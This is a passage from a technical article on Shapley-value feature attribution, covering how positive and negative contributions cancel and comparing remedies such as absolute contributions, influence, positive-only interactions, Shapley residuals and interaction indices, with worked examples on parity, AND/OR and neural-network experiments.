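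The amount of cancellation is the difference between a feature's mean absolute contribution and the absolute value of its score. This difference is zero if all of the feature's contributions have the same sign, as they do for AND and OR, and positive otherwise. It is 1 for exclusive-or, 2/3 for three-bit parity and 1/3 for the switch. In the office-occupancy model, light and hour both have a mean absolute contribution of .20, but their Shapley values are −.04 and −.19 because more cancellation occurs for light.

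### Why absolute dividends exaggerate

Both measures are zero only for a null feature, but the absolute dividend sum can be far larger than any change the feature makes to the output.

In n-bit parity, each feature belongs to $\binom{n-1}{k-1}$ sets of k features, whose dividends have a size of 2^(k−1). So

$$D_i=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\binom{n-1}{k-1}\frac{2^{k-1}}{k}=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\binom{n}{k}2^k=\frac{3^n-1}{2n}.$$

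The last step uses the binomial theorem without its k = 0 term. With ten features, the sum is about 2,952, although flipping one feature never changes the output by more than 1 and the mean absolute contribution is exactly 1.

The exaggeration can occur even when a feature's marginal contributions don't cancel. In an OR of ten features, each feature has an absolute dividend sum of 102.3, while its Shapley value and mean absolute contribution are both 0.1. This can put features in the wrong order. Suppose an eleventh feature adds 5 to the output regardless of the others, so the model is OR(x₁, …, x₁₀) + 5x₁₁. Absolute dividend sums rank each of the first ten features above the eleventh, at 102.3 versus 5, even though their mean absolute contributions are 0.1 and 5.

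Large dividends of opposite sign can add up to a small marginal contribution. Summing their absolute values prevents this cancellation, even when it is just part of how a sum of ANDs represents the model. The total can also change with the choice of terms. The absolute dividend sum is never smaller than the mean absolute contribution, so it is an upper bound, but often one too loose to be useful.

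### Influence

If a model outputs only 0 or 1, a feature's mean absolute contribution with Banzhaf weights is the share of coalitions for which switching the feature changes the output. This share is called the feature's influence in the analysis of Boolean functions, a branch of theoretical computer science. O'Donnell introduces it through voting, as the probability that one voter's choice decides the result when everyone votes at random.

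Each feature has an influence of 1/2 in a majority vote of three, 1/2^(n−1) in an AND or OR of n features, and 1 in parity. In a majority vote of n people, each person's influence falls slowly as n grows, roughly as √(2/(πn)), so each of 101 voters decides the result about 8% of the time.

Suppose switching on a feature raises the output for a share a of the coalitions and lowers it for a share b. Its influence is a + b and its Banzhaf value is a − b. One of O'Donnell's exercises is to show that the absolute Banzhaf value never exceeds the influence, and that the two are equal only if a or b is 0. For x₁ in the switch model, a and b are both 1/4, so the influence is 1/2 and the Banzhaf value is 0.

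Influence also has a formula in terms of the game's Fourier transform. If v̂(S) is the weight of the parity function for the set S and the outputs are 0 and 1, then

$$\text{Influence}_i=4\sum_{S\ni i}\hat v(S)^2.$$

O'Donnell's version has no factor of 4 because it uses outputs of −1 and 1. In the switch model, x₁ appears in two terms, with weights of 1/4 and −1/4. Their squares add up to 1/8, and multiplying by 4 gives an influence of 1/2. In parity, the only term besides the constant has a weight of −1/2, so each feature has an influence of 1 for any number of features.

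Squaring the parity weights removes their signs without exaggerating their total size. Different parity functions are uncorrelated across the 2^n coalitions, so the squared weights add up to the average of v². The AND functions behind the dividends overlap, so the squared dividends can add up to more than that average.

With Shapley weights, the mean absolute contribution of feature i is its influence averaged over all p from 0 to 1. The influence at p is the probability that switching feature i changes the output when each other feature is independently on with probability p. In the switch model, x₂ and x₃ differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which averages to 1/3, as in the table. For monotone functions, this average equals the Shapley value, as *On Boolean PCSPs with Polynomial Threshold Polymorphisms* (2025) notes.

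The definition extends to outputs that can be any number in more than one way. O'Donnell averages the squares of the changes, while *On the sum of L1 influences* (2013) studies the average of their absolute sizes. If a feature moves the output by 0.1 in 99% of coalitions and by 10 in the remaining 1%, the average size is about 0.2, but the square root of the average square is about 1. The squared version suits a reader who worries about rare, large effects.

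### The largest contribution

A score can also report only the largest size of an effect, regardless of how common the effect is. *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (2020) introduced such a score, which measures how much a feature helps prediction across a dataset by taking the feature's largest marginal contribution over all subsets of the other features. *Greedy Modality Selection via Approximate Submodular Maximization* (2022) uses this score to choose between data sources and notes that Shapley-based scores can underrate features that are correlated with one another.

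Taking the maximum fixes dilution as well as cancellation. Each feature in an OR of ten gets a score of 1, and adding more copies would not lower it. But the maximum shows only that a large effect exists, not whether it is typical. Every feature in the table above also gets a 1, and so would a feature in an AND of ten, which changes the output for only one of the 512 coalitions of the other nine features.

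The original score keeps the sign of the contribution. This works if adding features never makes prediction worse, but in other games a feature that only lowers the output would get a maximum of zero or less. The table therefore uses the largest absolute change.

The maximum is most useful when harm is rare. Kera, Yamauchi and Nagarajan (2026), in *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games*, describe a game with four useful players and two "distractors". Each distractor normally adds 5. But the four useful players together earn a bonus of 60 if no distractor is present, so the first distractor to join them changes the value by 5 − 60 = −55. The coalition of just the four useful players has a Shapley weight of only 1/30, so each distractor still gets a positive score of 5 − 60/30 = 3, which hides the possible loss of 55.

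The other measures show this to different degrees. A distractor has a positive total of about 4.8, a negative total of about −1.8, a mean absolute contribution of about 6.7, and a largest change of 55.

Kera and colleagues favour another approach, the least core. Its scores add up to v(N) and make the largest shortfall as small as possible, where a coalition's shortfall is its value minus the sum of its members' scores. Several sets of scores can meet these conditions. Two standard ways of choosing among them give each distractor −10, while one solver's raw output gave 5 to one distractor and −25 to the other.

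The least core does not help with exclusive-or, because it gives both features a score of 0. The two scores must add up to 0, and each feature alone has a shortfall of 1 minus its score, so the larger shortfall is smallest when both scores are 0.

### What goes missing with the signs

Magnitudes do not show direction. The feature x₁ has the same mean absolute contribution in the models x₁ and −x₁, so an applicant could learn that her debts mattered without learning whether they helped or hurt. Reporting the positive and negative totals separately avoids this.

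Magnitudes also do not add up to the prediction. In exclusive-or, the mean absolute contributions total 2, while the output changes by 0 between the baseline and the input. Magnitudes measure how much the output depends on each feature and should not appear in a chart meant to break a prediction into parts.

Finally, magnitudes are not linear. For example, exclusive-or plus twice an AND is x₁ + x₂. Feature 1 has a mean absolute contribution of 1 in exclusive-or, 1 in the doubled AND, and 1 in their sum, where linearity would require 2. If a model averages many decision trees, averaging the trees' Shapley values gives the model's Shapley values, but averaging their mean absolute contributions does not generally give the model's mean absolute contributions.

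Averaging over the background references before or after scoring gives the same Shapley value, but it can give different magnitudes because taking absolute values is not linear. For the person with average income, income is null in the averaged game, so its mean absolute contribution is 0. But if one reference earns 20 more and another earns 20 less, income contributes −20 and +20 in the separate comparisons, and its mean absolute contribution is 20. To detect cancellation between references, magnitudes therefore have to be calculated before averaging.

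Li, Liu and colleagues argue in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) that linearity is a weakness of the Shapley value. They judge a ranking by switching players on in order from highest score to lowest and adding up the game's value after each step. Using a random search, they quickly found two four-player games in which the Shapley ranking is the best possible by this measure. When they added the two games, the Shapley ranking became the worst possible.

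The replacement scores come from the additive game closest to v. An additive game is a constant plus a fixed amount for each player in the coalition, and those amounts are the scores. The closest game minimizes the p-norm of the errors over all coalitions, so p = 2 gives ordinary least squares and p = ∞ minimizes the largest error. The scores are generally not linear in the game unless p = 2.

The fitted amounts are still zero for exclusive-or at every p. Swapping "on" and "off" for both features leaves the values of exclusive-or unchanged but reverses the sign of each amount in the additive game. If one set of amounts fits best, its negative therefore fits equally well, and so does their average, which is zero. Li and colleagues break ties by taking the smallest amounts, so the result is zero. This may not matter for their aim of ranking players, but it shows that giving up linearity does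 not in itself prevent false zeros. To prevent them, the signs must be removed before the averaging or fitting.

Liu tested whether this helps in practice by scoring training examples from the Iris dataset, which has measurements of 150 flowers from three species. The three scoring methods were the ordinary Shapley value, the positive total (which Liu calls the Zero Shapley Value) and the mean absolute contribution. For each method, Liu trained two kinds of classifier on the 35 highest-scoring flowers and again on the 35 lowest-scoring ones.

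| Score | Logistic regression, highest 35 | Logistic regression, lowest 35 | Support vector machine, highest 35 | Support vector machine, lowest 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 100% | 100% | 93.33% | 93.33% |
| Positive total | 100% | 63.33% | 96.66% | 90% |
| Mean absolute contribution | 100% | 60% | 96.66% | 90% |

With the ordinary Shapley value, the lowest-scoring flowers were as useful for training as the highest-scoring ones. Absolute values and the positive total were better at identifying flowers that a classifier doesn't need. Liu concludes that absolute values work best, but the results for these two scores differ only in one accuracy, 60% versus 63.33%. All the accuracies are multiples of one thirtieth, so if the test set had 30 flowers, that difference is one flower.

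Absolute values can also mislead when they are used to choose training data. A mislabelled example that consistently harms the classifier would get a high score, which is right for finding the examples that matter but not for deciding which ones to keep.

### Counting only positive interactions

Chang and colleagues remove negative terms at a different point. They start from the change that one feature makes to another's contribution. For features i and j and a coalition T without either of them, let

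$$I_{ij}(T)=\big[v(T\cup\{i,j\})-v(T\cup\{j\})\big]-\big[v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T)\big].$$

This is feature i's contribution after j has joined T, minus its contribution before. It equals the sum of the dividends of all sets that contain i, j and any number of features from T.

Now switch on the features one at a time in a random order. If i came first, it would contribute v({i}) − v(∅). Each feature that arrives before i changes this amount, so i's actual contribution is its solo effect plus all of those changes. Averaging over the possible orders gives

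$$\text{Shapley}_i=v(\{i\})-v(\varnothing)+\sum_{j\neq i}\;\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,I_{ij}(T).$$

The fraction is the probability that a random order starts with the features in T, followed immediately by j. With two features it is 1/2, so each feature in exclusive-or scores 1 + (−2)/2 = 0.

Chang and colleagues prove that all these interactions are non-negative exactly when the game is convex, meaning that a feature's contribution never falls as the coalition grows. AND is convex, but OR and exclusive-or are not. They argue that the Shapley value suits convex games, where cooperation always helps. In other games, negative interactions can lower the score of a feature that could raise the output. They attribute most negative interactions to redundancy or to an output that levels off, and they expect many in neural networks, which contain operations such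 as taking a maximum.

Aggregated Positive Interactions (API) avoids cancellation by replacing each negative I_ij(T) in the formula with zero. In a convex game, no I_ij(T) is negative, so API equals the Shapley value.

Their first example has eight binary features:

$$\max(x_1,x_2,x_3,4x_4)+\max(6x_5,6x_6,6x_7,7x_8).$$

Feature 4 adds 4 if it comes first in its group and 3 otherwise, so its Shapley value is 4/4 + 3 × 3/4 = 13/4. Feature 8 adds 7 if it comes first in its group but only 1 otherwise, so its Shapley value is 7/4 + 1 × 3/4 = 10/4. Chang and colleagues consider it counterintuitive that feature 8 scores lower than feature 4. API gives 4 to feature 4 and 7 to feature 8.

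The second example uses the sigmoid function σ, which rises from 0 to 1 and levels off at both ends:

$$10\,\sigma(7x_1+6x_2)+10\,\sigma(2x_3+0.1x_4).$$

Either x₁ or x₂ is enough to bring the first term close to its maximum of 10, so the interaction between them is almost −5. The Shapley value is 2.51 for x₁ and 3.73 for x₃, whereas the API score is 4.99 for x₁ and 3.81 for x₃.

No feature in either example lowers the output, so no marginal contributions cancel. The low Shapley values come from dilution, and averaging absolute contributions would give the same values. API gives higher scores because, in both examples, it equals the effect of switching on the feature alone. In the first example, the eight API scores are 1, 1, 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 7, which add up to 32, while the output is only 11.

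It is debatable whether the new ranking is better. Feature 8 adds more than feature 4 when each is switched on alone. But when every feature is on, removing feature 8 lowers the output by 1 and removing feature 4 lowers it by 3. The contrast is even larger in the sigmoid example, where removing x₁ lowers the output by about 0.02 and removing x₃ lowers it by 3.66. API ranks x₁ first even though x₁ adds little once x₂ is on. This ranking makes more sense for finding features that can produce a high output than for finding features that the output depends on.

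### Tests on images and text

Chang and colleagues also tried API on neural networks. They divided each photograph from ImageNet, a large image collection, into 400 patches and treated each patch as a feature. Exact calculation is impossible with so many features, so they sampled 100 random orders of the patches and estimated the interactions from the network's gradients.

On one image classifier, the high API scores for a picture of a red panda concentrated on the eyes, nose and front paws, while the sampled Shapley values were more spread out. On a second classifier, the researchers measured the output after adding the top 30% of patches and after removing the bottom 30%. They report better results for API overall but acknowledge that KernelSHAP, a standard way of estimating Shapley values, sometimes scored better. They suggest errors in the gradient approximation may be the cause.

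Another test added patches from the highest score to the lowest until the predicted class probabilities nearly matched those for the full image.

| Method | Average number of patches needed, out of 400 |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 343 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 282 |
| KernelSHAP | 272 |
| API | 203 |

API needed 41% fewer patches than Integrated Gradients, 25% fewer than KernelSHAP, and 28% fewer than sampled Shapley values. The last comparison is the most informative because those Shapley values come from the same sampling scheme but include the negative interactions. These results are good evidence that API finds a small set of patches sufficient for the prediction. They do not test whether the low-scoring patches are unimportant, because a redundant patch or one that lowers the output could also come late in the order.

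For text, the researchers used a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative, and highlighted the 20% of word pieces with the highest scores. In one negative review, the Shapley values highlighted only "hardly be", while API highlighted "can hardly be taken seriously on any level". In a positive review, API highlighted "i really liked this movie". The paper reports no numerical test of whether the classifier relied on these phrases, though they look sensible to a human reader.

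The computation is slow. Ten random orders took about 55 seconds per image on a workstation graphics card, and the scores looked stable after 30 orders, or roughly three minutes.

### Where positive-only scores still give zero

Whether API detects cancellation depends on the sign of the output. The table compares API with the mean absolute contribution, first for the small models and then for the same models with the output negated.

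| Feature | Mean absolute contribution, either way | API | API with the output negated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either feature of AND | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Either feature of OR | 1/2 | 1 | −1/2 |
| Either feature of exclusive-or | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Any feature of three-bit parity | 1 | 5/3 | 1/3 |
| x₁ in the switch model | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In negated exclusive-or, each feature lowers the output by 1 on its own, giving a dividend of −1, and their interaction has a dividend of +2. API keeps the interaction because it is positive, so each feature's score is −1 + 2/2 = 0, the same false zero as before. API removes negative interactions but not negative solo effects, which can still cancel positive interactions.

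This can easily happen in practice, because people usually explain the probability of a classifier's predicted class. Exclusive-or outputs 0 at the input (1, 1), so the predicted class is "0", whose probability is 1 minus exclusive-or. Subtracting the baseline value leaves the negated game, in which API gives both features zero.

Chang and colleagues write that an API score of zero means a feature cannot raise the output, "strictly speaking, in 0-normalized games". A game is 0-normalized if every feature has a value of zero on its own. API is then a sum of non-negative terms, so a score of zero means that no interaction is positive. The feature's contribution starts at zero and never rises, so the feature can never raise the output. Negated exclusive-or is not 0-normalized because each feature has a value of −1 on its own.

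Subtracting the solo effects makes any game meet the condition. Doing this to negated exclusive-or leaves twice an AND, for which API gives each feature a score of 1. But the explanation then needs two numbers for each feature, the score of 1 and the solo effect of −1.

A feature that is not null can still score zero, even in a 0-normalized game. In negated AND, each feature does nothing alone and lowers the output by 1 when the other is on. API gives both features zero, which is correct if the question is whether they can raise the output. Chang and colleagues advise against discarding negative interactions in tasks where a fall in the output matters, such as predicting a quantity. They also show two versions that shrink negative interactions instead of removing them.

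Positive interactions can also exaggerate a feature's importance, though much less than absolute dividends do. In n-bit parity with even n, API gives each feature a score of n/2. With ten features, each scores 5, although the output can change by at most 1.

### Shapley residuals

The Shapley residual from Kumar and colleagues leaves the Shapley value unchanged and indicates when a feature's contribution varies between coalitions.

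Each coalition corresponds to a corner of an n-dimensional cube. Two corners share an edge if their coalitions differ by one feature, and each edge carries the change in v from adding that feature. The gradient of v is the list of all these changes. Feature i's partial gradient, written ∇_i v, keeps the changes on feature i's edges and is zero on all the others.

The method then looks for a game v_i whose full gradient is as close as possible to this partial gradient. If feature i always adds the same amount c, the match is perfect: v_i equals c when i is on and 0 otherwise. In any other case, something is left over. The algorithm has four steps:

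1. Calculate the partial gradient ∇_i v from the values of all coalitions.
2. Find the game v_i that minimizes the sum of squared differences between its gradient ∇v_i and ∇_i v.
3. Subtract to get the residual, r_i = ∇_i v − ∇v_i.
4. Calculate the Shapley value, which is v_i(N) − v_i(∅).

The second step is a projection, like dropping a perpendicular from a point to a plane. The Shapley value comes from the point where the perpendicular meets the plane, and the residual is the perpendicular.

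With two features, the cube is a square and the residual is easy to find. Let feature 1 contribute a when feature 2 is off and b when it is on. The changes in any real game add up to zero on a trip around the square, because the trip ends where it began. In feature 1's partial gradient, they add up to a − b. The best fit spreads this mismatch evenly over the four edges, so each edge of the residual has a size of |a − b|/4. The length of the residual is therefore

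$$\|r_1\|=\sqrt{4\left(\frac{a-b}{4}\right)^2}=\frac{|a-b|}{2}=\frac{|d(\{1,2\})|}{2}.$$

This is 1 for exclusive-or and 1/2 for both AND and OR, so it triggers the warning for AND and OR even though none of their contributions cancel. The residual detects interaction, which can occur without cancellation.

In an example from the paper, every feature has a Shapley value of 1 in both x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and x₁ + 2x₂x₃ at the input (1, 1, 1), when the background features are independent and average zero. All residuals are zero in the first model, but x₂ and x₃ have nonzero residuals in the second, which correctly indicates that their effects depend on each other. These two residuals sum to zero, which shows that x₂ and x₃ do not interact with x₁. But x₂ never lowers the output here, since it adds either 0 or 2 depending on x₃.

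If v conditions on the known features, a residual can appear even for a model without interactions. Kumar and colleagues consider the model x₁ + 3x₂ at the input (1, 1), for features with correlation α. The Shapley values are 1 + α and 3 − α, and for positive α each residual has length 2α. Here the residuals measure the dependence between the features in the data.

For games with more features, the Fourier weights give a general formula for the length:

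$$\|r_i\|^2=2^{n+1}\sum_{S\ni i}\hat v(S)^2\left(1-\frac{1}{|S|}\right).$$

Apart from a constant, this is the influence formula with an extra factor that removes the feature's solo term and gives larger sets more weight. The terms cannot cancel each other because they are all squares.

Kumar and colleagues divide the length of the residual by the length of the gradient to compare residuals across experiments. This ratio does not separate cancellation from other interactions either. With the gradient restricted to the feature's own edges, the ratio is 0.71 for exclusive-or, 0.5 for a two-way AND, and 0.89 for an AND of ten features. The AND of ten features has the largest ratio even though none of its terms cancel.

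Kumar and colleagues intend the residual as a warning to attach to a Shapley value, not as a measure of importance. They say that further research must establish whether people can use it to make better decisions. Their algorithm requires the value of every coalition, which limits it to about 20 to 30 features, because 30 features form about a billion coalitions.

For larger models, mean absolute contributions are easier to estimate. A program that samples random orders to estimate Shapley values already calculates the marginal contributions, so it only has to keep a second total of their absolute values. If v is itself estimated from a random sample of background data, the random errors average out in a signed score but their absolute sizes do not, so a null feature can appear to have an effect. Using the same background sample for both values in each subtraction prevents this when the model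 ignores the feature, because the two values are then identical.

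## Breaking the score down by interaction order

Absolute values can reveal that a feature matters, but not which interactions cancelled. Another remedy is to keep the signs and split the score by interaction order. For exclusive-or, a chart with a separate bar for each order would show the cancellation as +1 next to −1. In other models, the chart fails to show the cancellation because positive and negative terms of the same order also cancel within a single bar.

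### A curve for each feature

The polynomial that Heidari and Rabusseau use to compute scores can also serve as a report, because it keeps the orders apart. Call it g(t), and let D_k be the feature's order total for order k. Then

$$g(t)=D_1+D_2\,t+D_3\,t^2+\cdots+D_n\,t^{n-1}.$$

As in the parity models, g(t) is the feature's average marginal contribution when each of the other features is independently on with probability t. The Banzhaf value is the height of this curve at t = 1/2, and the Shapley value is the area under it from 0 to 1, a result that Heidari and Rabusseau credit to a 1972 paper by Guillermo Owen.

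| Model | g(t) | At t = 0 | At t = 1/2 (Banzhaf) | At t = 1 | Area (Shapley) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AND of ten | t⁹ | 0 | 0.002 | 1 | 0.1 |
| OR of ten | (1 − t)⁹ | 1 | 0.002 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Exclusive-or | 1 − 2t | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Three-bit parity | (1 − 2t)² | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Ten-bit parity | (1 − 2t)⁹ | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

For exclusive-or, the curve is a straight line that falls from +1 to −1 and crosses the axis halfway. The triangles above and below the axis each have an area of 1/4, so they cancel. For an OR of ten, the curve drops quickly from 1 to 0.39 at t = 0.1 and then approaches zero without going below it. A curve crosses the axis only if the feature raises the output for some coalitions and lowers it for others, so dilution alone cannot produce a crossing.

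A curve that stays on one side of the axis does not show that a feature's contributions all have the same sign. For three-bit parity, the curve is U-shaped and touches the axis at t = 1/2, although each feature lowers the output for half of the coalitions. The ten-bit curve crosses the axis but stays within about 0.01 of zero from t = 0.2 to t = 0.8. In that range, coalitions of odd and even size are almost equally likely, so contributions of +1 and −1 nearly cancel at each t, before anyone calculates an area.

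The order totals are also hard to read because they can be much larger than the output. In ten-bit parity, they start at 1, −18 and 144 and reach 5,376 for sets of seven features, while the output stays between 0 and 1. The same information is easier to read as the feature's average contribution to coalitions of each size. In ten-bit parity, these averages are +1, −1, +1 and so on, starting from size 0. They can never exceed the feature's largest effect, and their unweighted average is the Shapley value.

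### Games whose curves always balance

The exclusive-or curve has the symmetry g(1 − t) = −g(t), so its area is zero. Every feature's curve has this symmetry if each coalition has the same value as its complement, the coalition of all the features it leaves out. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, call such a game even. Exclusive-or is even because the empty and full coalitions both have value 0, and the two single-feature coalitions both have value 1.

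Any game is the sum of an even part and an odd part:

$$v_{\text{even}}(S)=\frac{v(S)+v(N\setminus S)}{2},\qquad v_{\text{odd}}(S)=\frac{v(S)-v(N\setminus S)}{2}.$$

Fumagalli and colleagues prove that the Shapley value depends only on the odd part of a game. In an even game, a feature's contribution to a coalition S is the negative of its contribution to the coalition of all other features outside S. The Shapley value weights these two contributions equally, so they cancel.

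This also explains why parity scores alternate between 0 and 1/n. Apart from a constant, parity is a single Fourier term, which is an even function when n is even and an odd one when n is odd. (A game need not be even for every feature to score zero. The model that outputs 1 when exactly two of three features are on is not even, since {1, 2} has value 1 and {3} has value 0.)

### Cancellation within one order

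For the switch feature x₁, which decides whether the model outputs x₂ or x₃, the curve is zero everywhere because its dividends of +1 with x₂ and −1 with x₃ cancel in D₂. A chart with one bar per order would therefore show x₁ as a null feature, as would the averages by coalition size.

There are two ways to repair the chart. One is to plot positive and negative terms separately within each order, which would give x₁ bars of +1/2 and −1/2 for pairs after the Shapley value's equal split. The other is to report each pair separately in a table, so that different pairs are no longer added together. A table of pairs has no separate place for dividends of order 3 and above, however, and the usual tables add them to the pairs, where they can cancel again.

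### SHAP interaction values

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced the most widely used table of pairs. It builds on an older measure, the Shapley interaction index. As before, let I_ij(T) be the change in feature i's contribution to T when feature j joins. The index averages I_ij(T) over all coalitions T of the other features and gives each size of T the same total weight.

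The pair has its own curve, the expected value of I_ij(T) when each other feature is on with probability t. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) defines such a curve for a set of any size. The area under the pair's curve is the index, which works out as

$$\text{Index}_{ij}=\sum_{S\supseteq\{i,j\}}\frac{d(S)}{|S|-1}.$$

Lundberg and colleagues arrange these numbers in a square table with a row and a column for each feature. Each pair's index is split equally between the two features' rows. The diagonal holds the main effects, each defined as the feature's Shapley value minus its halves of the pair indices. Each row therefore adds up to that feature's Shapley value.

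With only two features, the main effects are the features' own dividends. For exclusive-or, each feature has a main effect of +1 and an interaction share of −1. The table shows both terms, which the score hides by adding them together. It also shows both terms for light in the office-occupancy model.

The table also works for the switch. The row for x₁ has a main effect of 0, a share of +1/2 with x₂ and a share of −1/2 with x₃, so a reader can see at once that x₁ is involved in two opposing interactions. More generally, Bordt and von Luxburg prove that such a table recovers every dividend when the model has no interactions beyond pairs. (With conditioning, the features must also be independent.)

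Three-bit parity does have an interaction beyond pairs, but the table doesn't show it. Features 1 and 2 have an interaction of −2 when feature 3 is off and +2 when it is on. The index weights the two cases equally, so it is zero. The formula gives the same result, since the pair's dividend is −2, the triple's is 4, and −2 + 4/2 = 0. All three pairs score zero, so the table has 1/3 in each place on the diagonal and 0 everywhere else. The model (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/3, which has no interactions, produces the same table.

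In larger parity models, either the feature scores or the pair terms are zero, but never both. The pair's curve is −2(1 − 2t)^(n−2), so the area under it is −2/(n − 1) when n is even and 0 when n is odd. In ten-bit parity, the table splits each feature's score of 0 into a main effect of +1 and nine pair shares of −1/9. When n is odd, each feature has a positive score that does not reveal any cancellation.

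### The Shapley-Taylor index

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2020) proposes a different table. In the version that stops at pairs, each feature and each pair keeps its own dividend, and the dividend of any larger set of s features is divided equally among the s(s − 1)/2 pairs in that set. For three-bit parity, each feature gets +1, and each pair gets −2 + 4/3 = −2/3.

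Both indices average the same interactions, −2 and +2, but with different weights. The Shapley interaction index treats features 1 and 2 as a single player and puts the players in a random order. Feature 3 comes before the merged player half of the time, so both weights are 1/2. The Shapley-Taylor index puts all three features in a random order separately and switches on only those that come before both 1 and 2. Feature 3 comes first with probability 1/3, so the result is −2 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = −2/3. The Shapley-Taylor index is also the area under the pair's curve after multiplying the curve by 2(1 − t), which gives small coalitions more weight.

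Dhamdhere and colleagues argue for their index mainly because it is efficient, meaning that its terms add up to v(N) without any leftover main effects. The older Shapley interaction index can exaggerate interactions. For an AND of n features, its values for the pairs add up to n/2, although the output rises by only 1. They also give the model x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c·x₁x₂x₃, in which each feature adds 1 on its own. SHAP interaction values give a smaller main effect when c is positive, and a negative one when c is large enough. The paper puts this main effect at 1 − c/3, but its formula gives 1 + c/3 − c/2 = 1 − c/6, so the objection still holds but the sign changes at c = 6 instead of c = 3.

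Their best example is a majority vote. With three voters, two votes are enough to pass a motion, so voters 1 and 2 have an interaction of +1 when voter 3 abstains and −1 when voter 3 has already voted in favour. These average to zero, so the Shapley interaction index is zero for every pair, although no voter can decide the outcome alone. The Shapley-Taylor index gives each pair 1/3.

However, the Shapley-Taylor index has blind spots of its own, as other three-feature models show.

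| Model | Shapley value | SHAP main effect | Shapley interaction index, each pair | Shapley-Taylor, each feature | Shapley-Taylor, each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the three | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| AND | 1/3 | −1/6 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| OR | 1/3 | 5/6 | −1/2 | 1 | −2/3 |
| Majority | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Parity | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | −2/3 |
| Exactly two on | 0 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 0 | 0 |

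SHAP interaction values are the same for majority, parity and a plain average. The Shapley-Taylor index is the same for parity and OR, so it does not separate cancellation from dilution. In both of those models, each feature adds 1 on its own and the output with all three on is 1, so efficiency and symmetry force each pair to get (1 − 3)/3. For "exactly two on", every Shapley-Taylor number is zero, as it would be for a model whose output never changed. SHAP interaction values do detect that model, so an analyst learns more from both tables than from either one alone.

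Each entry in these tables is a fixed weighted sum of dividends, so the tables fail for the same reason as single scores. We can check a table by using it to predict the outputs of other coalitions. For example, the parity table with 1/3 on the diagonal predicts an output of 2/3 when two features are on, but the actual output is 0.

On real models, these tables often show terms of opposite sign. Dhamdhere and colleagues applied their index to a random forest that predicts house prices from 13 features. Most of the influential pairs were substitutes. When the two features lowered the predicted price, their interaction was positive and offset part of the drop. They suspect the cause is correlation between features, which would make the features redundant but need not reverse any feature's effect. In a film-review classifier, they also found interactions that opposed the main effects of the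 words involved.

### Adding more orders

If pairs are not enough, the table can include triples and larger sets. Bordt and von Luxburg define n-Shapley values, where n is the largest interaction order included, not the number of features. At n = 1, these are the Shapley values. At n = 2, they are the SHAP interaction values, with the two halves of each pair added together. When n equals the number of features, they are the dividends.

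Each step calculates the Shapley interaction index for the next larger sets and then corrects all the smaller terms so that the total stays the same. For three-bit parity, the three reports look like this:

| Largest order in the report | Each feature | Each pair | The triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | – | – |
| 2 | 1/3 | 0 | – |
| 3 | 1 | −2 | 4 |

The last step multiplies the triple's value of 4 by −1/2 and adds the result, −2, to each pair. It also multiplies the 4 by 1/6 and adds the result, 2/3, to each feature. Going from order 1 to order 2 changes nothing, so an analyst who stopped there because nothing changed would miss every interaction in the model.

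Bordt and von Luxburg also designed a chart for these reports. Each feature has a stack of coloured segments, one colour per order, and each interaction is split equally among its features, keeping its sign. Suppose features 2 and 3 have an interaction of +0.1, and features 3 and 4 have one of −0.1. Feature 3 gets segments of +0.05 and −0.05, which would cancel in a single total for that order. Showing them separately would also expose the switch. Bordt and von Luxburg acknowledge that the chart does not show which features interact with which, so a reader would have to look up the partners in the underlying table.

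They used the full decomposition to compare four kinds of classifier on four small datasets. The typical interaction order varied widely between classifiers. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of similar training examples, had interactions of very high order, although it tended to be less accurate than a model with no interactions. A report that stops at pairwise interactions would therefore omit much of what some ordinary models compute.

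### Positive and negative strengths in neural networks

Cheng and colleagues, in Quanshi Zhang's group in Shanghai, measure interactions in neural networks by summing the positive and negative terms of each order separately. This gives each order a positive strength and a negative strength. The terms come from the group's mixture of AND and OR interactions.

They trained three image classifiers, each on a different dataset, and a BERT model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. They decomposed each model's output, measured as the log-odds of the correct class. For each image, they chose ten patches at random as the features and masked a patch by filling it with the average colour of the dataset. For text, the features were words. They discarded every term smaller than about 2% of the average change in output between the fully masked and complete input, then averaged the strengths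 over many inputs.

Before training, most of the strength was in the middle orders, and the positive and negative sides looked alike. Cheng and colleagues call this shape a spindle. During normal training, the spindle shrank, and low-order terms came to dominate. Once the network began to overfit, meaning that the gap between its error on new data and its error on the training data widened, the change in strength again formed a spindle. Adding random noise to a trained network's parameters, or small adversarial changes to its input, also produced a spindle.

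The spindle may be less informative than it looks, because random noise would produce the same shape. Ten features form 10 sets of one, 252 sets of five and 1 set of ten. If every term were random noise of about the same size, the totals would therefore peak in the middle, with equal positive and negative strengths. Cheng and colleagues derive their formula for the spindle from this assumption, and it fits their measurements well. So the terms that appear during overfitting behave much like noise that cancels out on average.

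In a related paper from the same group, *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report that high-order, mutually offsetting terms appear during overfitting on only some inputs, which they call confusing samples. In two image classifiers, inputs with a high training loss tended to have many such terms, while the other inputs had mostly low-order ones. But some high-loss inputs had few terms of any kind, and some confusing samples still got confident predictions.

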